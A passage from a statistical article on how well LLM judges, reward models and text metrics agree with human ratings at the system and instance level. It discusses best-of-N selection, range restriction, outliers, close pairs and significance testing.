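| Skywork-Reward | Reward model | 8 billion | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | 8 billion | 0.78 |

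Without ties, a tau of 0.83 means that the judge put about 91% of system pairs in the same order as the voters. The figures are slightly high for the language models, because each is the best result from several prompts and aggregation methods, while a reward model has no prompt to vary. Even so, three small reward models matched or nearly matched a language model 50 times their size. Developers train reward models to choose between two answers, so training for the instance-level task can also produce a good ranker of systems.

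Judging single outputs and ranking systems are related abilities, but Gera and colleagues found that judges with higher accuracy on RewardBench were not always better at ranking systems. RewardBench measures how often a judge picks the better of two given answers. Uneven errors would explain this mismatch, and across the 48 configurations, judges that over- or underrated particular systems more strongly did tend to have a lower tau (*r* = −0.56).

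Gera and colleagues mention other possible causes. Their comparison prompt differed slightly from the one RewardBench uses. Developers of reward models also aim for high RewardBench scores, so some newer models may be fitted too closely to that benchmark. The comparison is also limited because judges and voters read different texts. Chatbot Arena's data on these votes did not include the prompts or answers, so Gera and colleagues had to assume that the Arena-Hard prompts were similar enough to the voters' prompts.

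Gao, Liu and colleagues avoided this last problem. They tested 12 language models as judges, each choosing the better of two answers, and ranked the judges in three ways.

1. **System level, against Chatbot Arena.** The judges compared the answers of 18 systems, and a Bradley–Terry model turned their choices into a ranking. A judge's score was the Spearman correlation between this ranking and Chatbot Arena's. On the Arena-Hard prompts, the scores ran from 0.28 for the two weakest judges to 0.94 for GPT-4o.
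2. **Instance level.** A judge's score was the share of single pairs on which it agreed with a human. The pairs came from AlpacaFarm, MT-Bench and both halves of LLMBar, one with natural answers and one with answers designed to mislead a judge.
3. **System level, against the AlpacaFarm ratings.** AlpacaFarm records which of 22 systems wrote each answer. Gao, Liu and colleagues could therefore turn the same human choices into a ranking of systems and check the judges against that.

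The instance-level and system-level results on AlpacaFarm use the same prompts, systems and human choices, and differ only in whether the choices are aggregated by system. Yet they rank the 12 judges quite differently. The two system-level methods rank the judges very similarly, even though they use different systems and prompts.

This is the cleaner of the two studies, because different texts cannot explain the gap. Chance could explain some of it, since judges of similar ability can easily swap places when they are compared on only 22 systems. But the system-level rankings of judges are unlikely to be mostly chance, because the one from AlpacaFarm closely resembles the one from Chatbot Arena. Gao, Liu and colleagues caution that their findings depend on the datasets and models they chose, and that their open-weight judges were fairly small. The misleading half of LLMBar agreed less with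 the system-level results than the natural half did, and they suggest this is because no real system wrote the answers in the misleading half.

Both studies used judges from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges make fewer errors, so their results on ranking systems and on judging single outputs can diverge less, but the systems that developers want to compare have also improved.

### Which uses need which evidence

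The right way to test an evaluator depends on how people will use its scores. A developer choosing between two models compares their average scores. Other users rely on individual scores when they remove poor examples from a training set, reward a model for each answer during training, or generate several answers and keep the best.

| Use | What the judge has to get right | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
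| Choosing between models | The order of averages over many inputs | System-level correlation or pairwise accuracy, on systems about as close as those being compared |
| Keeping the best of several answers | The order of answers to one prompt | Correlation within prompts, and the quality of the answers it picks |
| Training a model on the judge's scores | Differences between answers to one prompt | Accuracy on pairs of answers from the model in training |
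| Filtering data | Whether each text is good enough to keep | Accuracy on single texts, especially near the cut-off |

The first row specifies systems of similar quality because Gao, Liu and colleagues found that agreement with Chatbot Arena drops sharply on close pairs. Filtering, unlike the two uses above it in the table, applies a fixed cut-off to texts written for different prompts. The judge must therefore give low scores to all the answers to a prompt if they are all poor, which isn't necessary when it only has to pick the best one.

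A high system-level correlation is not enough for the last three uses, as an extreme case shows. If the council's evaluator recognised each program by its style and gave all of program A's summaries 70 points, all of B's 68, and so on down the residents' ranking, its system-level correlation would be perfect. But if staff asked program A for four versions of one summary and used the evaluator to pick the best, all four would score 70.

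### Picking the best of four answers

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a judge with a respectable overall correlation helps in choosing the best of several answers to the same prompt. The data contained 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four answers each. Three answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, one of them with different instructions, and the fourth came from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, breaking ties at random. Landesberg then compared these choices with reference scores included in the data, treating those scores as an imperfect stand-in for true quality.

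The main measure is the share of the possible gain that the judge captures:

(quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

If four answers have quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, picking one at random gives an average quality of about 0.74, and picking the best gives 0.90. A judge whose picks averaged 0.78 would capture about a quarter of the possible gain over random choice.

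Across all 20,000 answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but the judge captured only 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random guessing. Most of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, like those between long and short meetings in the council's case. These differences don't help the judge choose among four answers to the same prompt. They made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Once Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

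Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the scale's 101 values, and it gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt.

The 0.47 is a global correlation over single answers, so the study does not show what a judge with a system-level correlation of, say, 0.95 would achieve. Landesberg accepts that aggregate measures can suit comparisons between whole models. But a system-level correlation contains even less information than a global one about how well a judge chooses among one system's answers, because averaging by system discards all differences between them.

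Five other judges, tested on 500 of the prompts, varied widely:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt correlation for all five judges. The better judges scored higher on both, so the overall correlation was of some use for choosing among them, but it overstated how well each would select answers. Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to capture half the possible gain.

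The choice of answers can also inflate the overall figure. The dataset contained a deliberately bad answer to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Including these answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the gain from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at telling the other four answers apart.

Imperfect reference scores explain at most part of the low gain. The share captured was still only about 30% on 512 mathematics problems, where each answer is either right or wrong.

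Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each separately, removes most ties. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's tie rate fell from 60% to 4%, and the share of the gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised the figures for both methods. The advantage disappeared when the judge chose among four answers by comparing every pair. GPT-4.1 mini captured 12% of the gain that way, against 26% with separate scores, and GPT-5 captured 69% against 80%. These tests used only 100 and 40 prompts, too few to settle which format is better for four answers, but they show that a result for two answers may not hold for four.

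## How the choice of systems raises or lowers the correlation

Adding deliberately bad answers inflated the correlation in Landesberg's study. The choice of systems can affect a system-level correlation just as strongly. An evaluator that correlates almost perfectly with human ratings across systems of very different quality can hardly correlate with them at all across systems of similar quality.

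### Why the spread of quality matters

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that the human averages measure each system's quality *q* exactly, and that the evaluator's average score is *q* plus an error *e* that is unrelated to *q*. With a large input set, the error consists mostly of system bias, because chance errors on single outputs average out. Let σ<sub>*q*</sub> be the standard deviation of quality across the systems, or their *spread*, and let σ<sub>*e*</sub> be the standard deviation of the errors. The two sets of scores have only *q* in common, so their covariance is σ<sub>*q*</sub>². Pearson's coefficient divides this by both standard deviations:

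*r* = σ<sub>*q*</sub>² / [σ<sub>*q*</sub> √(σ<sub>*q*</sub>² + σ<sub>*e*</sub>²)] = σ<sub>*q*</sub> / √(σ<sub>*q*</sub>² + σ<sub>*e*</sub>²).

The table gives results for errors with a standard deviation of 1. The last two columns also rely on the assumption that quality and errors are normally distributed.

| Spread of quality | Pearson's *r* | Expected Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
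|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 65% |

The evaluator and the size of its errors are the same in every row. Kendall's tau falls along with Pearson's coefficient because an error of a given size is more likely to reverse the order of two systems that are close in quality. The probability of ordering a pair correctly is Φ(*d* / (σ<sub>*e*</sub>√2)), where *d* is the difference in their true quality and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 98% for *d* = 3 and 64% for *d* = 0.5.

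Medical researchers have misread the same effect. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist measurement and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was weak or absent among patients in the middle range of body mass index, and the researchers took this to be a fact about those patients. Bland and Altman divided another group of people, with an overall correlation of 0.82, into four bands of body mass index. The correlation was lower in every band than in the whole group because each band covered a narrower range. They warn that a low coefficient in a restricted group does not show that two measurements are unrelated.

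A low correlation among similar systems shows that the evaluator's errors are large compared with the differences between those systems. The errors may be no larger than they are for other systems, but they still make the evaluator less useful for choosing between similar ones.

Conversely, a varied set of models can produce high correlations between scores that measure different things. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) matched each of 132 language-model benchmarks with the one it correlated with best, and the median correlation was 0.97. The paper cautions that some high correlations are between benchmarks from unrelated fields and reflect which models happened to have scores on both. In one such case, only five models had scores on both, and the strongest model overall tended to do best on each. An evaluator that measured only general ability could likewise correlate well with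 Chatbot Arena, even if it missed much of what voters care about in an answer.

### Outlier systems

A single outlier can widen the range of scores enough to determine the correlation. In the council's example, including program E raises the standard deviation of the residents' averages from 2.2 to 14.9 and changes Pearson's coefficient from −0.80 to 0.98.

A short calculation shows how far this can go. Take a group of systems whose human and evaluator scores are completely unrelated, and scale both sets of scores to a standard deviation of 1. Then add one system that lies *k* standard deviations below the group's average on both scales. If there are now *N* systems in total, the correlation is

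*r* = *k*² / (*k*² + *N*).

A single outlier can produce a high correlation even when the automatic evaluator's scores and the human ratings are uncorrelated across the other systems. If nine of ten systems show no correlation and the tenth is *k* standard deviations above their mean on both measures, Pearson's *r* across all ten is 0.71 for *k* = 5 and 0.91 for *k* = 10, and it approaches 1 as the outlier moves further away.

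Mathur and colleagues measured the effect on the metrics and translation systems of WMT's 2019 contest. They first needed a rule for identifying outliers. The usual method is to count how many standard deviations a system lies from the mean, but the outlier itself shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation. They therefore used medians:

1. Find the median human score, and each system's distance from it.
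2. Take the median of those distances and multiply it by 1.483, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation when scores are normally distributed.
3. Divide each system's distance from the median score by this figure, and remove the system if the result is more than 2.5.

The council's residents gave the five programs average ratings of 70, 68, 66, 64 and 30. The median rating is 66, and the programs' distances from it are 4, 2, 0, 2 and 36. The median distance is 2, or 2.97 after scaling. Dividing each distance by 2.97 gives 12.1 for program E and no more than 1.4 for any other program. By the usual method, E is only 2.0 standard deviations below the mean and would be kept.

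The rule uses only the human scores. A system that people rate as average and a metric rates as terrible would also stand out on a plot of the two scores, but removing it would delete evidence of the metric's error.

Twelve of the 18 language pairs contained at least one outlier. The table gives Pearson correlations for five of them, first with all systems and then without the outliers. ESIM is a trained neural metric, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text instead of a human translation.

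| Language pair | Systems (outliers) | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 (2) | 0.97, then 0.81 | 0.99, then 0.93 | 0.92, then −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 (2) | 0.85, then 0.58 | 0.98, then 0.90 | 0.34, then 0.69 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 (1) | 0.96, then 0.97 | 0.99, then 0.99 | 0.44, then 0.35 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 (1) | 0.83, then 0.97 | 0.88, then 0.99 | −0.57, then 0.82 |
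| English–Russian | 12 (1) | 0.98, then 0.95 | 0.99, then 0.99 | −0.77, then 0.13 |

For English–German, YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from two poor systems. Removing them narrows the range of quality, but that can't fully explain why YiSi-2's correlation disappeared, because ESIM still reached 0.93 on the remaining 20 systems. The outliers also hid differences between metrics. BLEU was 0.02 behind ESIM with all 22 systems and 0.12 behind without the outliers. Mathur and colleagues drew random samples of ten systems and found that all metrics correlated above 0.97 whenever the sample contained the worst system.

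English–German is an extreme case. Removing outliers lowered BLEU's correlation in ten of the twelve language pairs, but by less than 0.1 in seven of those ten.

In Gujarati–English, removing the outlier raised BLEU's correlation from 0.83 to 0.97, because most metrics had scored that system too highly. YiSi-2's error was worse in English–Russian, where it gave a poor system a very high score. Overrating a bad system is a serious error, and a correlation computed without that system hides it. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

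Outliers at the top of the range can matter as well. Kobayashi, Mita and Komachi (2024), in *Revisiting Meta-evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*, tested M², a metric that compares a system's edits to a text with the edits in a reference correction. Across 12 neural systems, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.79. They then added other texts to the comparison:

- **The uncorrected text** raised the correlation to 0.93. It contains no edits, so M² gives it the lowest score, and human raters also placed it last.
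- **Two fluent rewrites**, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5, lowered the correlation of the original 12 to −0.24. Human raters ranked them first and second, but M² scored them poorly.
- **All three texts together** gave 0.57.

The correlation for SOME, a metric trained on human ratings, stayed between 0.89 and 0.97 throughout. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend using the 12 systems as a baseline and adding the fluent rewrites to test whether a metric can handle such text. A developer whose corrector is a language model needs the result with the rewrites included, since the corrector's output may resemble the rewrites more than the output of the 12 systems.

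### Are evaluators worse at ranking the best systems?

Qingsong Ma and colleagues, who organised WMT's 2019 metrics contest, found that in seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation fell as they narrowed the group to the best systems. It was near zero or negative for the top four. This seemed to show that metrics fail on high-quality translations.

Mathur and colleagues doubted this explanation. If it were right, the correlation should have dropped most clearly in the four language pairs whose best systems were close to human quality. The correlation dropped in two of them, but it held steady for English–Russian and rose for English–Chinese. It also dropped for English–Kazakh, where even the best systems were far below human quality.

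Researchers suspected that using few systems made the correlation unstable. To keep the number constant, they sorted the systems by human score and calculated the correlation for each group of four adjacent systems, from worst to best. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for the top four. The two groups share three systems, so a real change in BLEU's reliability is very unlikely to explain the difference. Groups of eight gave steadier correlations, with no consistent trend as system quality rose.

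Large swings in correlation are normal with only four systems. If two sets of four normally distributed scores are unrelated, every value of Pearson's coefficient from −1 to 1 is equally likely, so one time in ten it will be above 0.9 or below −0.9. In grammar correction, Kobayashi and colleagues found that most metrics' correlations swung between positive and negative across groups of four systems but were fairly stable across groups of eight. Mathur and colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to show whether metrics become less reliable as system quality rises.

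A study of summaries separated the level of quality from its range. Maxime Peyrard had reported in 2019 that metrics disagree with each other about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, pointed out that high-scoring summaries also cover a narrower range than all summaries together. They collected several hundred machine-made summaries of each document and divided them into three bands by average metric score. On data from the Text Analysis Conference, a yearly contest, the agreement between BERTScore and ROUGE-2 was as follows:

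| Summaries | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| All | 0.66 |
| Lowest third of the range | 0.24 |
| Middle third | 0.38 |
| Top third | 0.33 |

Bhandari and colleagues found that metrics agreed little with each other in every quality band, and least in the lowest. This pattern is better explained by the narrow range within each band than by high quality. However, the study compared metrics on single summaries and did not measure their agreement with people.

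A study of many more translation systems gives some support to the original worry. For *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) collected 56 to 63 successive versions of Google Translate's output, from 2018 to 2024, in each of 12 translation directions. They had no human ratings, so they assumed that newer versions were better and counted how often each metric scored the newer of two versions higher. They compared only versions less than a year apart, within groups of 36 successive versions, moving from the earliest group to the latest. Every metric became clearly less accurate over time in at least seven of the 12 directions, but some results went the other way. For English–German, the trained metrics improved while BLEU and other surface metrics got worse.

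Wu and colleagues read the trend as support for Ma's finding. But if Google Translate improved more slowly in later years, versions a few months apart would have been closer in quality, and accuracy would have fallen even if the metrics' errors had stayed the same size. Distinguishing these explanations would require human ratings of the size of each improvement.

### Counting only close pairs

Removing outliers still leaves many pairs of systems that are easy to rank. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that researchers should test a metric on the kind of comparison they use it for. They surveyed recent summarisation papers and found that new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points, a measure that counts shared single words. The systems in one of their two validation datasets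 formed groups about 5 points apart.

Their remedy is to calculate Kendall's tau only from pairs of systems whose metric scores differ by less than a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.5 points, ROUGE-1 did little better than chance:

| Dataset | Systems | Tau, all pairs | Tau, gap under 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 16 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm | 25 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

BERTScore did better than ROUGE, with a tau on SummEval of 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the closest fifth of pairs. Because ROUGE's overall tau is positive, Deutsch and colleagues still expect a long series of improvements in ROUGE score to produce better systems on average, even though many of the individual improvements are not real.

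Xu and colleagues applied this method to the chatbot benchmarks, using the Chatbot Arena ranking as the human reference. They estimate that papers using AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or WildBench typically report improvements of about 2 points, so they paid particular attention to pairs of systems separated by less than that. The WildBench row is for WB-Reward, the version with three anchor models.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Gap under 2 points | Under 5 | Under 10 |
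|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| WildBench | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

A tau of 0.20 means that about 60% of pairs are in the right order. A 1-point gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval is therefore only weak evidence that people would prefer the new model. The tau for MT-Bench falls similarly, from 0.79 over all pairs to 0.35 for pairs whose scores differ by less than half a point out of 10.

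Gao, Liu and colleagues chose close pairs by the gap between the systems' Chatbot Arena ratings, not by the evaluator's own scores. They excluded pairs whose 95% confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena overlapped, to avoid penalising a judge for failing to separate systems that voters had not separated either. Across the 18 systems, agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge as the gap narrowed. With GPT-4o judging answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell by about 0.25, from a little over 0.7, for pairs up to roughly 40 rating points apart. A 400-point lead on Chatbot Arena's scale means odds of 10 to 1, so a model with a 40-point lead should win about 56% of votes against the other.

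### How well the close-pair results hold up

Choosing pairs by the evaluator's gap helps a reader judge how likely a reported gain of, say, 2 points is to be real. Choosing them by the human gap helps a developer judge how likely the evaluator is to detect a slight human preference for one model. The two methods can select very different pairs. Xu and colleagues list the WildBench and Chatbot Arena scores of 21 models. Yi-1.5-34B and Nemotron-4 340B are less than 1 point apart on WildBench, but 52 points apart on Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 8B and Yi-1.5-34B are only 5 points apart on Chatbot Arena, but 29 points apart on WildBench.

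The evaluator's gap is a poor basis for comparing evaluators, because each is tested on different pairs and their scales differ. The 21 models' WildBench scores run from −72 to 32, so a 2-point difference there is very small. Any evaluator that makes errors must also approach 50% accuracy as its reported gap approaches zero. The gains that papers report are small enough for this drop in accuracy to matter.

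Among the same 21 models, WildBench makes mistakes only on pairs with similar human ratings. Leaving out two ties on Chatbot Arena, it orders 198 of 208 pairs correctly. All ten errors are among the 46 pairs no more than 40 rating points apart, where it is right 78% of the time. The other 162 pairs, more than three quarters of the comparisons behind its tau of 0.90, were too easy to produce a single error.

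A single, constant error in the scores of length-controlled AlpacaEval accounts for most of the difference between its high overall agreement and its low agreement on close pairs. If each model's score has an error of nearly 3 points, the normal model predicts that the chance of ranking a pair correctly rises with the reported gap, from 50% at zero to roughly 69% at 2 points and 89% at 5 points. If the pairs are also spread evenly over the range of gaps, tau should be 0.20 for gaps under 2 points, 0.44 for gaps under 5 and 0.68 for gaps under 10. The reported values are 0.20, 0.52 and 0.73.

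Noisy human ratings could also lower agreement on close pairs. If human raters put the truly better system first in only 60% of such pairs, a perfect evaluator would agree with them on 60% and have a tau of 0.20. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* notes that even a metric that predicted the true human average would not correlate perfectly with a noisy estimate of it. This problem is serious for the summarisation results, because Deutsch and colleagues estimate that two human rankings of the same systems, each based on a different random sample of documents, would have a tau of about 0.80 to 0.85 at best. Most of the disagreement would presumably involve close pairs.

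This objection is weaker against the chatbot results, because Gao, Liu and colleagues excluded the pairs that voters had not clearly separated and still found a sharp fall. However, this rule removes many of the closest pairs, so their study provides little evidence about the smallest differences.

The number of pairs is a bigger limitation. The closest fifth of SummEval's 120 pairs is 24 pairs, so ROUGE's tau of 0.08 means it ordered 13 correctly and 11 incorrectly. Deutsch and colleagues say that so few pairs could make it hard to reach definitive conclusions. WildBench's 0.46 is based on only 11 pairs, and it ordered 8 of them correctly. One more error would have reduced its tau to 0.27, and random guessing would get at least 8 right 11% of the time. Xu and colleagues left this value out of their main table because fewer than 15 pairs qualified. They attribute WildBench's better result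 to its use of several anchor models, but 11 pairs are too few to establish that.

Developers often compare two versions of one model, whereas most of the close pairs here are unrelated models that happen to have similar ratings. Versions of one model may be easier to rank, because a judge biased toward a model's style will probably overrate both versions, and the shared error will cancel. In the earlier statistical model, with an error standard deviation of 1 and a quality difference of 0.5, the evaluator ranks the pair correctly 64% of the time if the two errors are independent and 79% of the time if their correlation is 0.8.

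Human preferences between related models may also be clearer than the models' Bradley–Terry scores suggest. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the scores predict. For related models in general, the predicted odds were about 9% too close to even. Correcting for this would raise a predicted win rate of 56% to about 58%, a small change for any one pair.

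On the other hand, Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may be unable to choose reliably between the nearly identical answers that two versions often give. The Google Translate data come closest to testing this directly, because they consist entirely of successive versions of one product. For versions less than a year apart, Wu and colleagues found that the best metric, COMET-22, preferred the newer one 74% of the time, and BLEU 68%. Both figures are well above chance but far below the near-perfect agreement one would expect from the headline correlations. This scoring also counts a metric as wrong if it correctly prefers the older version after an update made the translations worse.

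The objections do not overturn the main result, that agreement is much lower on close pairs than a correlation over all systems suggests. This result follows from the spread formula for any evaluator with errors of a fixed size. The data for summaries and chatbots also show it, whether the evaluator's scores or human ratings define the close pairs. The exact values for particular evaluators, and any ranking of evaluators based on them, are much less certain. The studies also do not establish that evaluators make larger errors on better systems.

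A developer can use the spread formula to estimate what a published correlation means for a different set of systems. Across Xu and colleagues' 21 models, WildBench's Pearson correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.97, and the Arena ratings have a standard deviation of 81 points. Solving the formula for the error gives

σ<sub>*e*</sub> = 81 × √(1/0.97² − 1) ≈ 20 rating points.

The expected correlation is only about 0.7 for a group of models whose ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and about 0.45 if the standard deviation is 10 points. These estimates assume that WildBench's errors are equally large for all models. Readers can't make such estimates if a paper reports the correlation without the spread of the ratings.

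## Uncertainty from few systems and noisy human ratings

WildBench's correlation of 0.97 comes from 21 models. A different set of 21 models or a different set of voters would have produced a different value. A published coefficient is therefore an estimate with random error from both the choice of systems and the human ratings, and the choice of systems usually contributes more.

### Why the number of systems counts

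The council's residents make 1,500 readings, but a system-level correlation reduces them to five points, one for each program. Doubling the readings would make each point more precise but would not add any points. Five other programs might show a quite different relationship between the evaluator's scores and the residents' ratings.

The usual way to calculate a confidence interval is the Fisher transformation. It converts *r* to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal, adds a margin on each side, and converts the results back. For *N* systems, the 95% interval runs between the two values of

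tanh(arctanh *r* ± 1.96/√(*N* − 3)).

If *r* is 0.90 and there are ten systems, arctanh *r* is 1.47 and the margin is 1.96/√7, or 0.74. The limits of 0.73 and 2.21 convert back to correlations of 0.62 and 0.98. The formula does not include the number of inputs or ratings.

| Systems | 95% interval for *r* = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
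| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

WildBench calculates some correlations on only its top six systems, which are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely. The intervals start at 0.64 for WildBench, 0.37 for Arena-Hard and 0.29 for AlpacaEval, and all three end at 0.99 or above.

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives the constants for computing confidence intervals around rank correlations. For Kendall's tau, the 95% margin after Fisher's transformation is 1.96 × √0.437/√(*N* − 4), where *N* is the number of systems. Arena-Hard's tau of 0.80 over 20 systems then has an interval from 0.65 to 0.89, which corresponds to between 82% and 95% of system pairs being in the same order as in the human ratings.

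These intervals assume normally distributed scores and a random sample of systems. But developers use whichever systems already have human scores, and the intervals do not account for an unrepresentative selection, such as one that includes an outlier.

Wei recommends at least five systems because a correlation across fewer cannot be significantly different from zero. An evaluator that ordered five systems at random would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching the human ranking exactly. But an evaluator meant to replace people needs to show more than a nonzero correlation. Even with nine systems, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* could not determine from tau alone whether judges' errors were systematic or random.

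### Resampling inputs, systems or both

Deutsch and colleagues also calculate intervals by bootstrapping, which does not require normally distributed scores. They randomly draw rows (systems) or columns (inputs) from the two tables of scores, with replacement, until they have tables of the original size, then recalculate the correlation. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval's meaning depends on whether they redraw systems or inputs.

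| Redrawn | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Inputs only | How much might the correlation change if the same systems answered new inputs? |
| Systems only | How much might it change if other systems answered the same inputs? |
| Both | How much might it change with other systems and new inputs? |

The council needs the answer to the last question, because it will use the evaluator to assess a sixth program on future meetings.

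To compare the methods, Deutsch and colleagues randomly split the systems and inputs of three summarisation datasets into halves. They calculated a 95% interval for the correlation between the metric QAEval and human ratings on one half, then checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. The table shows how often it did in 1,000 trials, using Pearson's coefficient.

| Method | TAC 2008 (58 systems) | SummEval (16) | REALSumm (25) |
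|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Resample inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Resample systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Resample both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Resampling only the inputs did worst on all three datasets because more of the variation comes from the systems. Deutsch and colleagues recommend resampling both inputs and systems, which gave coverage closest to 95%. However, the correlation on the other half of the data also has random error. If both errors are normal and equally large, a correct 95% interval for the *true* correlation would contain the other half's result only 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling systems alone does reasonably well, while resampling both is better suited to predicting the result of another study of the same size.

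The intervals from resampling both were wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts shared two-word sequences, the interval for Kendall's tau was 0.49 to 0.74 on TAC 2008 and −0.09 to 0.84 on SummEval. On SummEval, ROUGE-2 might therefore misorder anywhere from one in twelve pairs of systems to more than half of them. Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely but still advise researchers to rely less on automatic metrics.

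Language-model judges have the same problem. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten judge set-ups on English conversations from Chatbot Arena, using the 20 models with the most votes. It measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) and agreement on the ranking with Spearman's coefficient.

| Measure (95% interval) | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 122B | DeepSeek V3.2 |
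|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.12 (0.09–0.15) | 0.14 (0.11–0.17) | 0.15 (0.12–0.18) | 0.13 (0.10–0.16) |
| Spearman | 0.75 (0.41–0.93) | 0.67 (0.28–0.87) | 0.69 (0.29–0.92) | 0.78 (0.47–0.92) |

Kappa rises steadily with the size of the Qwen model, as expected. The smallest of the three Qwen models has the highest Spearman coefficient, but the intervals are too wide for this order to mean much.

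### Testing whether one evaluator beats another

Overlapping intervals do not show that two evaluators are equally good. Both coefficients come from the same systems and the same human ratings, so an unusual set of systems tends to raise or lower them together. The Williams test takes this into account by using the correlation between the two evaluators. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are their correlations with the human scores and *r*<sub>12</sub> is their correlation with each other, then

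*t* = (*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>) √[(*N* − 1)(1 + *r*<sub>12</sub>)] / √[2*K*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 3) + ¼(*r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub>)²(1 − *r*<sub>12</sub>)³],

where *K* = 1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>² − *r*<sub>2</sub>² − *r*<sub>12</sub>² + 2*r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>12</sub>. A table of Student's *t* distribution with *N* − 3 degrees of freedom gives the *p*-value.

Suppose two evaluators have correlations of 0.95 and 0.90 with human scores across ten systems. If their correlation with each other is 0.90, *t* is 0.99 and the one-sided *p*-value is about 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With the same correlations, the difference would be significant only with about 25 systems. If their correlation with each other is 0.98, *t* is 2.44 and *p* is about 0.02 with only ten systems. Evaluators this similar make mostly the same errors, so chance is less likely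 to produce a gap of 0.05 between them.

The WMT organisers declared a metric a winner if no other metric significantly beat it. Wei points out that nine metrics shared the win for Chinese–English translation in 2017.

The Williams test also misses many real differences between metrics when correlations are low. Deutsch and colleagues created versions of ROUGE-1 that ignored a random share of each summary's words, which almost certainly made them worse than the original. On SummEval, the test almost never detected the difference. In WMT's 2019 German–English results, where the metrics' average correlation was 0.9, the test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs of metrics. When the researchers shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, only three pairs remained significant.

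They instead prefer a permutation test like the one Gao, Hu and colleagues used, which shuffles the two metrics' scores on individual summaries to see how often chance alone gives a larger gap. This test detected the damaged versions of ROUGE most often. When it was applied to TAC 2008 and SummEval, QAEval and BERTScore had significantly higher system-level correlations than several other metrics. No other metric consistently beat ROUGE.

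The simulation measured how often each test finds a real difference, but not how often it reports a false one. False positives are a concern because shuffling scores across 100 summaries gives both metrics nearly the same average for every system. The gaps between the shuffled metrics are tiny, so the real gap can look significant even if it arose from the particular 16 systems in the dataset. A significant result is safer to read as a finding about those systems than about systems in general.

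### When a metric can beat a human evaluation

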